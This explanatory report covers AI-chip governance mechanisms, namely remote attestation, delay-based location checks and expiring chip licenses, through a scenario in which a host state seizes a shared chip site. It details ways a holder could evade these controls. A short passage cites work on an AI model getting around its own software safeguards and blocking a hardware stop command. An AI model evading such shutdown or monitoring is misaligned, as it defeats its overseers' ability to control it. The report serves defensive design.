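# Remote attestation and expiring chip licenses when the holder of the chips goes offline

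## When one party holds the chips and others hold the permission to run them

AI chips, or accelerators, are the specialized processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Frontier developers use them in very large numbers, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Several researchers have proposed enforcing rules about AI through these chips because they are physical objects, and a handful of companies design and manufacture nearly all the advanced ones. Data and algorithms are harder to control because they copy easily and cross borders unnoticed.

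Two mechanisms recur in these proposals. Remote attestation is a signed report in which a device proves its identity and the firmware it runs to someone elsewhere. An expiring license is a signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time or amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows unless a new license arrives. Both assume that the holder physically possesses the chips, while one or more signers have the cryptographic keys needed to renew a license. This arrangement is easy to run while everyone cooperates, but harder if the holder disconnects the chips, sends false reports or stockpiles licenses.

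### Where the proposals came from

The idea of expiring chip licenses took its present form in January 2024, in work on American export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers were getting around the restrictions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed a security module on every data-center AI chip that would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released the report with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published a working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, on technical features that might exempt chips from export restrictions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip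 Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) credits both groups with "offline licensing", the usual name in this literature for expiring licenses, and works out a version that a firmware update might bring to chips already on the market.

In that setting, the natural party to sign the licenses is a government regulator, and the main concern is that the chip holder is a smuggler or a buyer who resells. If the regulator finds chips missing at an inspection, it stops issuing licenses for them.

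CNAS had already listed international agreements as a later use, and the next round of designs focused on them. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described a processor on each device that checks computations against rules, which decision-makers could change without altering the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed this into a system with a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and its supervising processor. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules, and the devices could require several states' approval before a large training run. In the companion report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that the design's most distinctive advantages are in international governance.

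With the change of purpose, the opponent is also different: a state that has joined an agreement, rather than a smuggler with a warehouse and a strong reason to stay hidden. The state has territory, guards, engineers and quite possibly its own signing key.

### The running case

In an invented case used throughout, three parties, perhaps states or blocs of states, agree to share control over 100,000 H100-class AI chips at a single site. A chip accepts a license renewal only if all three have signed it, so each party has a veto. Each license lasts seven days. This is close to the example license in Petrie's 2024 design, which allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, or about a week at 1.65 billion cycles a second, a plausible rate for such chips.

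The site is on the territory of one of the three parties. This party, the host, therefore holds the chips and is also one of the signers. On day 0 the host expels the other parties' staff, takes over the buildings and cuts every cable to the outside. The other two parties stop signing.

The host now has the chips, the electricity, the engineers and one of the three keys, but it lacks two signatures. It still has some time left because the chips have an allowance, which is the licensed running time or work remaining on their internal meters. The host may also have stored unused licenses. The allowance and any stored licenses together make up its reserve.

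### Signatures, nonces and firmware

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related large numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs with it. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. If a single character of the signed message changes, the check fails.

A chip therefore needs only the three public keys, and no network connection, to recognize a valid license. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes hardwiring the public keys into the circuit, so the main version of its license check has no secret for a holder to extract. The host could take every chip apart without learning anything that would help it forge the two missing signatures, but it might still find a way to make a chip skip the check.

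The chips must also reject genuine licenses that have already been used. Otherwise, their holder could reuse one week's licenses to run the site for years. One remedy is a nonce, a fresh random number that a reply must contain. The chip generates the number, the signers include it in the license they sign, and the chip accepts no license without it. Petrie proposes 128-bit nonces, which can take about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> values. With one license per chip per week, the site in the running case would use about 26 million licenses in five years, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is below one in 10<sup>31</sup>. Attestation uses nonces in the opposite direction. The party asking for a report sends a nonce with the request, and a recording of last month's report cannot contain it.

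Reports also need a signature, but the key that signs them is more exposed because it is inside a chip in the holder's building. Each chip has its own private key, fixed at manufacture, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public keys, so someone on another continent can confirm which chip produced a report. A holder who extracted a chip's private key could sign false reports in that chip's name. The extracted key would not help the holder sign a license, because the license signers' private keys, apart from the host's own, were never on the site.

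The remaining tools protect the code that performs the check. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device's components. If the license check is part of the firmware, a holder who could load different firmware could remove it. Secure boot prevents this by starting only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. But the manufacturer also signed older versions that lack the license check, so secure boot alone would still accept them. Rollback protection blocks these versions by storing a minimum version number in protected memory. The number can only increase, and the chip rejects any firmware below it.

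Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes in his 2024 paper, lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. He infers that the chip has the features that matter most for licensing, though he could not determine how much protected memory was free for recording used licenses. He also points to a limit of the ratchet. If a signed release has a flaw, a chip that never installs the next release keeps the flaw. In the running case this helps the host, which installs no updates after day 0 and can study one fixed version of the firmware for as long as it likes.

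### A report, a command and a permission

Attestation, kill switches and expiring licenses differ in what has to be sent and in which direction, but they are often grouped together. The terminology adds to the confusion. Petrie calls his 2025 design an off-switch, although nobody ever sends it a message to switch off.

Through attestation, the chips send reports that can show the other parties they are running the agreed firmware, but these reports give those parties no control over the chips. CNAS classes attestation as "verification", separate from the "operating licenses" that can halt a chip. If the cable is cut, the reports stop, and the outside parties learn only that they have stopped. A damaged line or a power failure could have the same effect, though in the running case the expelled staff's return home would show that the cutoff was deliberate.

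A kill switch works only if its command reaches the chips, so cutting the cable can defeat it. Before day 0, it seems like the strongest tool available because one message could stop the whole site within seconds. A radio or satellite link would not reliably replace the cable, because the holder can shield the building. Petrie rejects the kill switch on these grounds, and also with stolen chips in unknown locations in mind, and adopts a dead man's switch, named after the control that a train driver must keep pressing for the train to move.

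An expiring license lets a chip work until its allowance runs out, then halts it without a message from anyone. Cutting the cable does not affect the countdown, and the host cannot reset it without the two missing signatures. Petrie and colleagues suggest a slower rule of the same type, under which the supervising processor would block a chip that had not installed a firmware update in, for example, the past three months. If it held, this rule would also limit how long the host could stay on one version of the firmware.

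Licensing hardly depends on a network connection. Petrie's 2024 design covers chips that have none. The owner collects their identity numbers, sends them to the regulator (by email, at the simplest) and loads the licenses that come back. His 2025 paper lists a severed connection among the dangers to honest holders and recommends license periods of days, so that people have time to set up a satellite link or carry the messages on a storage device. A host that lost its connection in a storm could therefore keep its chips running as long as it still received signed licenses, without which even a connected host could not run them. The attestation reports do depend on the connection, so a host that cuts it prevents the other parties from seeing what it does to the chips next.

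### Covert and overt holders

How much protection a license needs depends on whether the chip holder fears detection. A covert holder breaks the rules while appearing to comply, whereas an overt holder breaks them openly and no longer cares about being detected. CNAS drew this distinction in 2024, along with a milder category of "minimally adversarial" settings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes what each kind of holder could do.

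Secrecy limits how many people can take part in tampering and how many chips they can tamper with. A company that wants to deceive its regulator can tell only a few trusted employees, any of whom might report it, and it can tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known deceptions of this type. A state could perhaps assign hundreds of specialists to a secret program, but it would still risk detection by foreign intelligence services and random inspections. Once the state breaks the agreement openly, these limits no longer apply. It could put thousands of experts to work, and once they found a method that worked on one chip, it could set up a production line for the rest.

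The host in the running example wants the site's computing power, so it would have to defeat the license check on each chip separately, unless it found a firmware flaw that it could exploit on every chip at once. A thief who wants a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, may need to break into only one device.

A tamper-evident seal is a casing that shows permanent marks if someone opens it. Suppose the host has secretly altered 1,000 of the 100,000 chips while pretending to comply, and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. If the seals are reliable, the chance that all 300 are intact is about 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 5 percent. Few covert holders would accept those odds, which is why CNAS considers tamper evidence potentially sufficient where occasional inspections are possible. The seals are worthless after day 0 because inspectors cannot get in, and even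 if they could, they would only find evidence of tampering by a party that had already seized the site openly.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish claims about what the chips have done from guarantees about what they will do. Evidence of tampering is enough to support the claims, but the guarantees require an enclosure that detects an intrusion and permanently disables the chip before the intruder can get around the check. Without it, the holder could make a promise and later dismantle the mechanism that enforces it. The *flex HEGs memo* sets the strictest requirement, that any technically viable bypass, even one using highly sophisticated physical tampering, must leave the device permanently inoperable.

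For practical purposes, Petrie and Aarne ask only that the drawbacks of circumvention outweigh its benefits for most actors in most circumstances. That is a sensible standard, but much of what deters a covert holder is the risk of exposure. An overt holder has already accepted exposure, so whatever still deters it must come from the time, equipment and ruined chips that each attempt consumes.

The same host can be a covert adversary first and an open one later. Before day 0, it has every reason to look compliant while it experiments on a few chips and quietly saves up licenses. Attestation and inspections can restrain it only before then. Afterward, the license check alone has to hold against people with unlimited access to the hardware. Petrie's 2025 design mainly addresses a clandestine, billion-dollar project outside any government. He treats a state that openly tries to unlock the chips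 it holds as the more ambitious threat model, and that model applies to the host in the running case if the host is a state.

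## Remote attestation, and what it does when reports stop or are false

Before day 0, the two outside parties in the running case monitor the state of the chips mainly through remote attestation. Cloud providers already offer it to customers who want proof that a rented machine runs the right software. In the cloud, the machine's owner wants the proof to succeed, and the threat comes from other customers or intruders. Attestation must meet a higher standard in an agreement between states, because the suspected party controls the building and can remove a chip to tamper with it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges the gap between the two standards to be substantial but narrowing.

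### One exchange, step by step

Suppose an outside party wants to check chip number 48,213. It generates a nonce and sends it to the chip.

The chip prepared part of its attestation report when it last started up. It starts in stages, beginning with a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon and nobody can rewrite. Before starting the firmware, this program computes a hash of it, a number usually 256 or 384 bits long that a standard formula derives from the entire code. Changing a single bit of the firmware produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to write different firmware with the same hash. Each stage hashes the next before starting it. The chip keeps the results, known as measurements, in registers that later software can add to but cannot overwrite without a restart.

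When the nonce arrives, the chip combines it with the measurements and its own identity in one message and signs it with its private key. According to Ansari, a protected area of the server's main processor can verify the H100's reports.

The outside party then makes four checks. The signature must match the public key for chip 48,213. The manufacturer's records must list that key as belonging to a genuine chip and show no later revocation. The nonce must be the one just sent. The measurements must equal the hashes of the agreed firmware, which the parties computed for themselves from a copy they had examined. If any check fails, the report is not evidence of compliance, though the failure may be worth investigating. At five kilobytes a report, each hourly check of all 100,000 chips would take only half a gigabyte of traffic.

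### What a good report leaves open

A passing report directly supports only two conclusions. Something with access to the chip's private key signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce and before the reply arrived, and the chip's startup code had recorded the agreed firmware at the last restart.

The measurements date from startup. If someone exploits a flaw in the agreed firmware to take control of the chip an hour later, the registers still contain the hashes of the agreed firmware and the report still passes. The host might also find a way to start different firmware between checks. If challenges come at unpredictable times and replies are due within seconds, the host cannot wait for a challenge and then restart the chip with the agreed firmware, because restarting a server takes minutes.

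Correct firmware also does not show what the chip is working on, so a chip whose measurements are all correct could be training a model that the agreement forbids. Chip designers can extend attestation to the program and data by using a protected mode that isolates a computation even from the machine's owner. Ansari considers the existing versions better suited to limited tasks on single chips than to a training run across thousands.

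The report also doesn't bind anyone to future behavior. All 100,000 chips could pass every check and send true reports one minute before the host cuts the cables.

### Location from signal delay

A host that plans to break the agreement might first move some chips to an undisclosed second site, so the outside parties also want to know where each chip is. Satellite positioning works poorly for this. Data centers block the signal, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers who faked it with about $200 of equipment. The report favors measuring network delay instead.

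The method adds a stopwatch to the attestation exchange. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the nonce and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that returns after time *t* comes from a distance of at most *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the journey out and back. *Quantum position verification* gives this as the simplest case of its subject. For a round trip of one millisecond:

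300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km

The limit has to be 150 kilometers because a holder might use a radio link. It would be 100 kilometers if the signal had to travel through glass fiber, where light covers only about 200,000 kilometers a second. Every tenth of a millisecond that the chip spends computing the signature adds 15 kilometers to the radius.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a holder can add delay but cannot remove travel time. A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one does not show where it is. Ordinary internet traffic is often slow. IAPS gives average round trips of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, a city roughly nine times as far away. At 150 kilometers per millisecond, the Shanghai figure allows a distance of 53,400 kilometers, more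 than the circumference of the Earth.

Accuracy therefore depends heavily on having a landmark nearby. With 167 landmarks, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* placed one Nvidia V100 chip within 270 kilometers of its declared site and a newer B200 within 44 kilometers. The V100's nearest reliable landmark was farther away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware, so money is not the obstacle.

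Anyone running such a network has to choose how to convert delay into distance. Under the strict speed-of-light rule, chips that are where they should be will often fail to prove it, perhaps more than half the time by IAPS's rough estimate. Rules calibrated to normal internet speeds give tighter limits on distance, but they assume that the holder has only a normal connection. A faster private fiber line makes a chip look closer to the landmark than it is. IAPS estimates that such a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk, about 100 kilometers, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which might deter a company but would not deter a state.

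Landmarks can also be attacked. To prove that a chip is within 150 kilometers of a landmark, the outside parties need a landmark that close, which in the running case may well be on the host's own territory. IAPS cites work in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometers. The parties could use many landmarks and guard them, but the host could most easily reach the ones that give the most precise locations.

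Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip, instead of the landmark, could time the exchange between them. The chip would not identify itself to the landmark, and would afterward report only that it is in a permitted area. An owner that does not want to disclose its sites might find this easier to accept. Outside parties would then rely on the chip's firmware for the result, as well as on the secrecy of its key.

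Even a perfect location check helps little on day 0, because the host seizes the chips exactly where the agreement says they should be. The check is useful earlier, for detecting quiet removal, but Avellar and Grunewald note that it works only once a chip is installed and networked. A chip in a crate, on a truck or on a warehouse shelf cannot reply.

### When the reports stop

O'Gara and colleagues propose that if a chip's reply arrives too late to rule out a forbidden location, the regulator should assume the chip is in one. A missing reply is the extreme case of a slow one, and IAPS includes chips that have stopped reporting among those that deserve suspicion.

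A missing or false report may raise suspicion, but it does not stop the chip from working. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on verifying where exported AI chips are, present this as a virtue. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* assures critics that a chip with delay-based location software would keep working normally wherever its owner moved it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, can indicate which country a customer's chips are in. This software also provides information but does not restrict the chips.

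How soon the outside parties raise an alarm depends on the interval *I* they set between scheduled reports and the grace period *G* they allow before treating a missing report as a violation. If the host disconnects a chip just before a report is due, the alarm comes after *G*. If it disconnects the chip just after a report, the alarm comes after *I* + *G*, because the next report isn't due until *I* has passed. A host that knows the schedule will disconnect just after a report, so the parties should plan for a delay of *I* + *G*.

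With hourly reports and a six-hour grace period, whoever monitors the reports notices that a chip has gone silent within seven hours. Daily reports with one day's grace take up to two days. Weekly reports with three days' grace take up to ten, by which time even a seven-day license issued just before the chip went silent would have expired. Reporting often takes few resources, so the grace period matters more. It exists because honest chips also go silent during crashes, repairs and network faults, and shortening it creates more false alarms to investigate.

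Suppose 0.1 percent of chips fail to report on an ordinary day, which is 100 chips at a site of 100,000. If the host cuts the cables, all 100,000 stop reporting, a change obvious without statistical analysis. The parties could shorten the grace period to minutes for cases where a whole site stops reporting. If the cause were in doubt, the other parties would have to find out by telephone, by satellite or by sending someone to the gate.

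Disconnecting a few chips a day is much harder to detect. If chips stopped reporting only because of faults that were independent of each other, the number not reporting each day would vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 10. A host that disconnected five more chips every day, and left them disconnected, would raise the average to 130 after six days, three standard deviations above normal. But real faults are not independent. One failed network switch can cut off a whole row of racks, so the normal count would vary more and the host's disconnections would take longer to detect.

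The host could also declare the missing chips broken, which would take them off the list. The outside parties would then have to judge whether the failure rate was plausible. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate the site would lose about 450 chips a year, or a little over one a day. A host reporting five a day would be claiming about four times the normal rate and would have to explain it. One extra chip a day would be difficult to challenge, because the study's rate is based on only about five replacements a year, far too few to establish the normal rate precisely. At one extra chip a day, the host could remove about 1,800 chips in five years, or 1.8 percent of the site.

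An agreement could close some of this gap by requiring the host to hand over every chip it declares dead. But a dead chip cannot sign a report, so inspectors would have to identify it by its physical structure and its label, which is easy to move to another chip.

### When the reports are false

A covert holder would rather keep sending reports, because regular reports that show nothing wrong attract no attention. The scheme assumes that the device key is secret, the reply is fresh, and the chip that replies is the chip in use. The holder can fake reports only if at least one of these assumptions is false.

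The key matters most because a holder that copied it could forge that chip's reports. O'Gara and colleagues note that the copy could also stay behind to answer the landmarks while the original chip was used somewhere else. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call protecting this key the main security issue for location reports. Each key works for only one chip, so a host that wanted to hide 1,000 chips would need 1,000 keys, though it might find a flaw that exposed many at once.

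In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to server processors extracted, in the laboratory, the keys that those processors use to sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD, the two main makers of such processors, say their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That position is reasonable for a company selling to cloud providers, which use fences and guards to keep strangers away from their servers. In the running case, however, the guards work for the attacker, so they would not prevent him from getting physical access to the processors.

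Freshness is the easiest of the three to secure, because a properly random nonce rules out recorded replies with almost no overhead. However, the nonce guarantees only that the signature is recent, and the measurements in the report may still describe a startup from weeks ago.

Even when every report is true, attestation may not show which chip is doing the work. If the host keeps 5,000 undeclared chips in the next hall, all 100,000 declared chips can pass every check while the others are never checked. A machine doing forbidden work might also relay its challenges to a compliant chip nearby and return the answers as its own. Timing cannot expose this relaying within one building, because 100 meters of cable adds about a microsecond to the round trip, far less than the normal variation in a network.

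Some researchers are trying to tie the reply to the physical chip. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by these small differences instead of by a stored key, so a holder would have no key to copy. Their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests, but whether it would work as well at scale is an open question. Even an error rate of 0.1 percent would misidentify 100 chips in each round at the running-case site, as many as are silent on an ordinary day. A fingerprint also does not establish that the recognized chip is the one doing the work.

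### Revocation, inspection and power meters

If the outside parties learn that a holder has extracted a key, they can revoke it, meaning they reject every later report signed with it. Mobile networks do something similar with stolen phones. IAPS describes how a network checks each phone's identification number against registers and refuses service if the owner has reported the phone stolen. Revocation is less effective for AI chips because a blocked chip can keep computing, whereas a blocked phone loses most of its value without the network.

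Revocation therefore only corrects the outside parties' records. They also have to discover that a key has been compromised before they can revoke it, for instance when the same identity replies from two places at once or an inspector finds a chip that someone has opened. If they revoke one key, an honest holder loses the use of one chip's reports, which is tolerable. If a design flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips, the parties would have to choose between trusting reports that anyone could forge and revoking all the keys, which would leave them with no attestation from the site.

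Inspectors can check whether the reports are true. Besides visits, Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which the authority names chips that the owner has to ship to a nearby office, such as an embassy, within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose the host has secretly moved 2,000 of the 100,000 chips, or 2 percent, and the authority requests 50 random chips a month. The chance that all 50 are still on site is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36 percent. Over three months it falls to 5 percent.

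Those odds assume that the host cannot fetch a missing chip in time. Avellar and Grunewald designed the deadline for export controls, where it is useful to show that a chip is still in the right country. If the host's second site were an hour's drive from the first, 48 hours would be ample time to fetch the chip. Inspectors would therefore have to be in the hall, pick the chips and see them immediately.

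Inspectors can be fooled too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme included setting up non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to count, after the real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs, and they regard an attestation from a powered-on chip as stronger confirmation than its serial number. Inspection and attestation each cover a weakness of the other here, because a replica cannot sign a report, and an inspector who stands at the rack and controls the connection can see which physical chip is replying.

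Neither method measures how much work the site is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes sensors outside the chips to log their power draw, which a forged report would not change. It says large undeclared workloads would show up as declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and physical signatures that do not match the jobs.

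A small amount of hidden work is hard to detect from a site's total power draw. The most powerful version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling. A thousand chips doing hidden work account for 0.7 megawatts, or 1 percent. To notice them, the outside parties would have to predict the site's legitimate consumption with an error of less than 1 percent, while the workload changes from hour to hour. Ansari adds that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and reports finding no published study of how often such monitoring raises a false alarm. Sensors on individual racks would make the calculation easier, but the site's meters would not register undeclared chips elsewhere on a separate electricity supply.

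None of these remedies works after day 0, though the others could still gather some evidence from a distance. Ansari mentions infrared imaging as a way to find undeclared data centers by their heat, and the same images might show whether a seized data center was still running at full power. A determined host could make that evidence less reliable by using electricity just to produce heat.

### Whether attestation is useless offline

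One could argue that remote attestation is useless because the host can cut the connection at will, and the chips then run exactly as they did before. In the running example, the expelled staff might even raise the alarm before anyone notices that the reports have stopped.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because most disconnections would be less conspicuous. A host might unplug 3,000 chips and leave the rest online, without expelling staff or causing any visible incident. With hourly reports and six hours' grace, the other parties would know within seven hours which chips had gone offline. Without attestation, they might not find out until the next inspection, possibly months later. Attestation would also make it harder for a host to study a few chips on a workbench before day 0, since it would have to keep them reporting, forge their reports or explain their absence.

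The last reports before a silence also remain useful, as a dated inventory of which chips were at the site and which firmware they had started. If the agreed firmware also reports each chip's internal meter reading, the outside parties know how much allowance each chip had left when the reports stopped, and can estimate when it will run out. They could not see any licenses that the host had stored elsewhere.

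By itself, attestation only warns others so that they can begin to respond. The value of that warning depends on what they can do in the time available.

If license renewal depends on attestation, the signers renew licenses only for chips that have recently sent good reports. A chip that stopped reporting would then halt when its allowance and any stored licenses ran out. IAPS discusses a related feature called region locking, which would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify. This would work like an expiring license, because a disconnected chip cannot prove its location and would halt after whatever grace period its designers had allowed.

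## How an expiring license works on a chip

Once the host has taken the chips offline and ignores every demand, only a mechanism already inside the chips can stop them. Designers therefore have to decide what a chip does when no message arrives. A chip that runs until it receives a stop command would keep running, whereas an expiring license makes the chip stop unless the license is renewed.

### A stop command and an expiring permission

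In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton senior thesis, Forzani (2026) designed a stop command in detail. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message. A small module on the chip checks the message using a stored secret key and a counter that prevents replays, then disables or slows the computation. The module picks the message out of the memory traffic at a point that is not visible to the operating system or the AI model, so software cannot reach it. Forzani verified the circuit on two designs for graphics processors, the family of chips that includes the H100. Authenticating a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is under a microsecond at 1.65 billion cycles a second. A seven-day license can take a week to disable or slow the computation.

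The thesis considers an AI model that gets around the safeguards in its own software. In that situation, the people who run the machines presumably want the stop command to arrive, whereas the host in the running case does not. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, accept that an AI model or hostile people may try to intercept or block a trigger that comes from outside. Cryptography lets the chip reject a forged message, but it cannot ensure that a genuine one arrives.

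Petrie chose a dead man's switch in his 2025 paper because of this weakness. To keep the chips running under an expiring license, the host has to bring in a message that only the other two parties can complete.

An expiring license can stop the chips of a holder who has broken no rule, because a renewal can fail through a lost file, a slow office or a disagreement between the signers. By contrast, an honest site keeps running if its link to a kill switch fails. A site could also have both mechanisms, with the stop command for speed and the license in case the command never gets through.

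### The firmware design

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) set out to design the simplest license check that a firmware update could deliver. The license is a small file containing the chip's ID, the license's own ID number and the number of clock cycles it allows. The signers sign all three together, so changing any of them invalidates the signature.

Suppose chip 48,213 starts up with license number 12 in its memory.

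1. Secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware. The firmware then looks in the chip's permanent memory for a license that the chip has not used.
2. The firmware makes four checks. The device ID in the license must be 48,213. The license ID must be higher than that of any license the chip has already used. The allowance must be a sensible number, so a negative one fails. The signature must match the signers' public key, which is part of the firmware.
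3. The firmware records in protected memory that the chip has used license 12, and adds the allowed cycles to the meter.
4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for one and does no computing until a valid license arrives.

The first check prevents a holder from running thousands of chips on one license. The second prevents reuse and requires the chip to store only one number instead of a list. It also forces the holder to use licenses in order. If chip 48,213 used license number 15 next, it would reject 13 and 14 from then on.

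Petrie's example license runs for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which takes a week only at the clock rate assumed in the running case. At 1.7 billion cycles a second it would last 6.8 days, and at 1.2 billion, 9.6 days. "Seven days" is therefore shorthand for a fixed number of cycles. A host could postpone the halt by slowing its chips down, but the chips would do less work each day.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, they track running time closely, and he only wanted to switch chips on or off. A chip probably also has several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering with one. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities that a license could limit, such as arithmetic operations, energy, or data moved to memory or between chips. A limit on data moved between chips would mainly affect work spread over many chips, such as large training runs. Today's chips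 already count many of these quantities for debugging, but the user can reset those counters, so a license meter would need ones that the holder cannot reset.

The amount of protected memory on a chip limits how quickly a refusal to renew its license can take effect. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in spare eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. If each license burns one fuse, a chip with 50 spare fuses and a working life of five years needs licenses that last about 37 days each. Weekly licenses would need about 260 fuses. With fewer fuses, each license must last longer, so a chip can keep running longer after the signers refuse to renew.

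For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes that each chip produce a request containing random data every time it starts and wait for the signers to approve it. The chip then needs no record of past licenses, though its owner has to contact the signers after every restart.

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. He compared the job with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its graphics cards in 2021. He thought those limits were probably harder to build, because the cards had to detect what kind of work they were doing, while a license check only has to count.

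### The embedded design

All of this depends on the firmware, so if somebody finds a way around one piece of code, the chip runs without a license. To guard against this, Petrie's 2025 design moves the check into the circuits and repeats it thousands of times on each chip.

Each repetition is a "security block", a circuit of fewer than 40,000 transistors that does the whole job itself. It first generates a nonce from electrical noise. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the signers, normally through the chip's owner. If the signers agree to a renewal, they sign a license for each nonce, and the controller gives each block its own license. The block checks the signature against the public key in its wiring and raises its allowance, which falls by one with every operation the block lets through.

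Every block also performs some small function that the chip needs. Petrie suggests addition, or a switch that sends data packets left if the first digit of their address is 0 and right if it is 1. When a block's allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing that function. The rest of the chip still has power and may work perfectly, but a fault in any part spoils the computation, so the chip is usable only until the first block runs out.

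Each block's security depends on nothing outside the block, so the controller needs little protection. If the holder corrupted it, the blocks would receive bad licenses or none, and the chip would stop. The blocks themselves may not withstand a holder with laboratory tools, which is the main reason for having thousands of them.

Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. But each block needs its own license, so with 1,000 blocks on each chip, the site in the running case would need 100 million licenses a week instead of 100,000. Each of the three parties would have to produce about 165 signatures a second on average, which an ordinary server can do.

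Petrie would vary the design of the blocks in case one method turned out to have a flaw. Some could replace the random nonce with the block's ID and a running count, burning one fuse-like element per license. About 2,000 of these elements would cover daily licenses for five years. Because anyone can predict the next count, signers could approve these licenses far in advance, whereas with a random nonce they have to wait until the block has produced it. Other blocks could use secret keys shared with the signers, in case quantum computers break today's public-key signatures.

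The simplest variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret random bits in the block and gives the signers a copy. The nonce specifies 50 positions in that list, and a valid license contains the bits at those positions. Every license reveals a little of the secret, so Petrie would renew the licenses for these blocks monthly instead of daily.

Nobody has yet shown that such a chip works. In April 2026 Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Petrie himself notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use.

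### What survives a power cut

Suppose a chip has used four days of a seven-day license when the power fails, and three more seven-day licenses are stored in its memory. In the firmware design, the chip loses the remaining three days because the meter's contents are erased when the power goes out. The stored licenses survive, so when the power returns, the chip can start the next one immediately and run for another 21 days without contacting anyone.

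In the embedded design, every block starts with zero allowance whenever the chip powers on. If a block also keeps its nonce in ordinary memory, a license already on its way when the chip restarts will no longer match when it arrives. Each restart therefore requires a new exchange with the signers, which might take seconds at a connected site. After day 0, however, a blackout of a few seconds would leave the host unable to restart the chips without the other two parties, even if the chips had days of allowance left before the blackout.

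Designers could instead have the chip save its balance. O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter that copies its value to permanent memory once an hour, with a capacitor that supplies enough power for a last copy when the electricity fails. In a version without the capacitor, the chip would round its recorded use up at every restart, so that the holder never gained from a power cut. Either version would be easier on an honest operator who has to restart servers for maintenance. But the host would no longer have to fear blackouts, so in an agreement like the one in the running case, the two outside parties may well prefer that a power cut erase the allowance.

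### Counting work or counting days

Both of Petrie's designs limit how much a chip can do, but not when it can do it. Suppose the host seizes the site with five days left on each meter. In the embedded design, an idle block doesn't run down the meter, so the host could leave the chips powered but idle for six months while its engineers prepared a particular job, then run them at full speed for five days. A license that expired on a calendar date five days after the seizure would lapse then, whether or not the host used the chips.

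O'Gara and colleagues suggest using real-time clocks to enforce expiring licenses. A license could carry a last date for activation, which would prevent a holder from saving up licenses and using them all at once. The chip would then have to track the date even though an adversary controls the building it is in. Its clock needs a battery to keep running when the power is off, and it must withstand attempts to slow it down by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply. If the clock ran at half speed, a seven-day license would last fourteen days.

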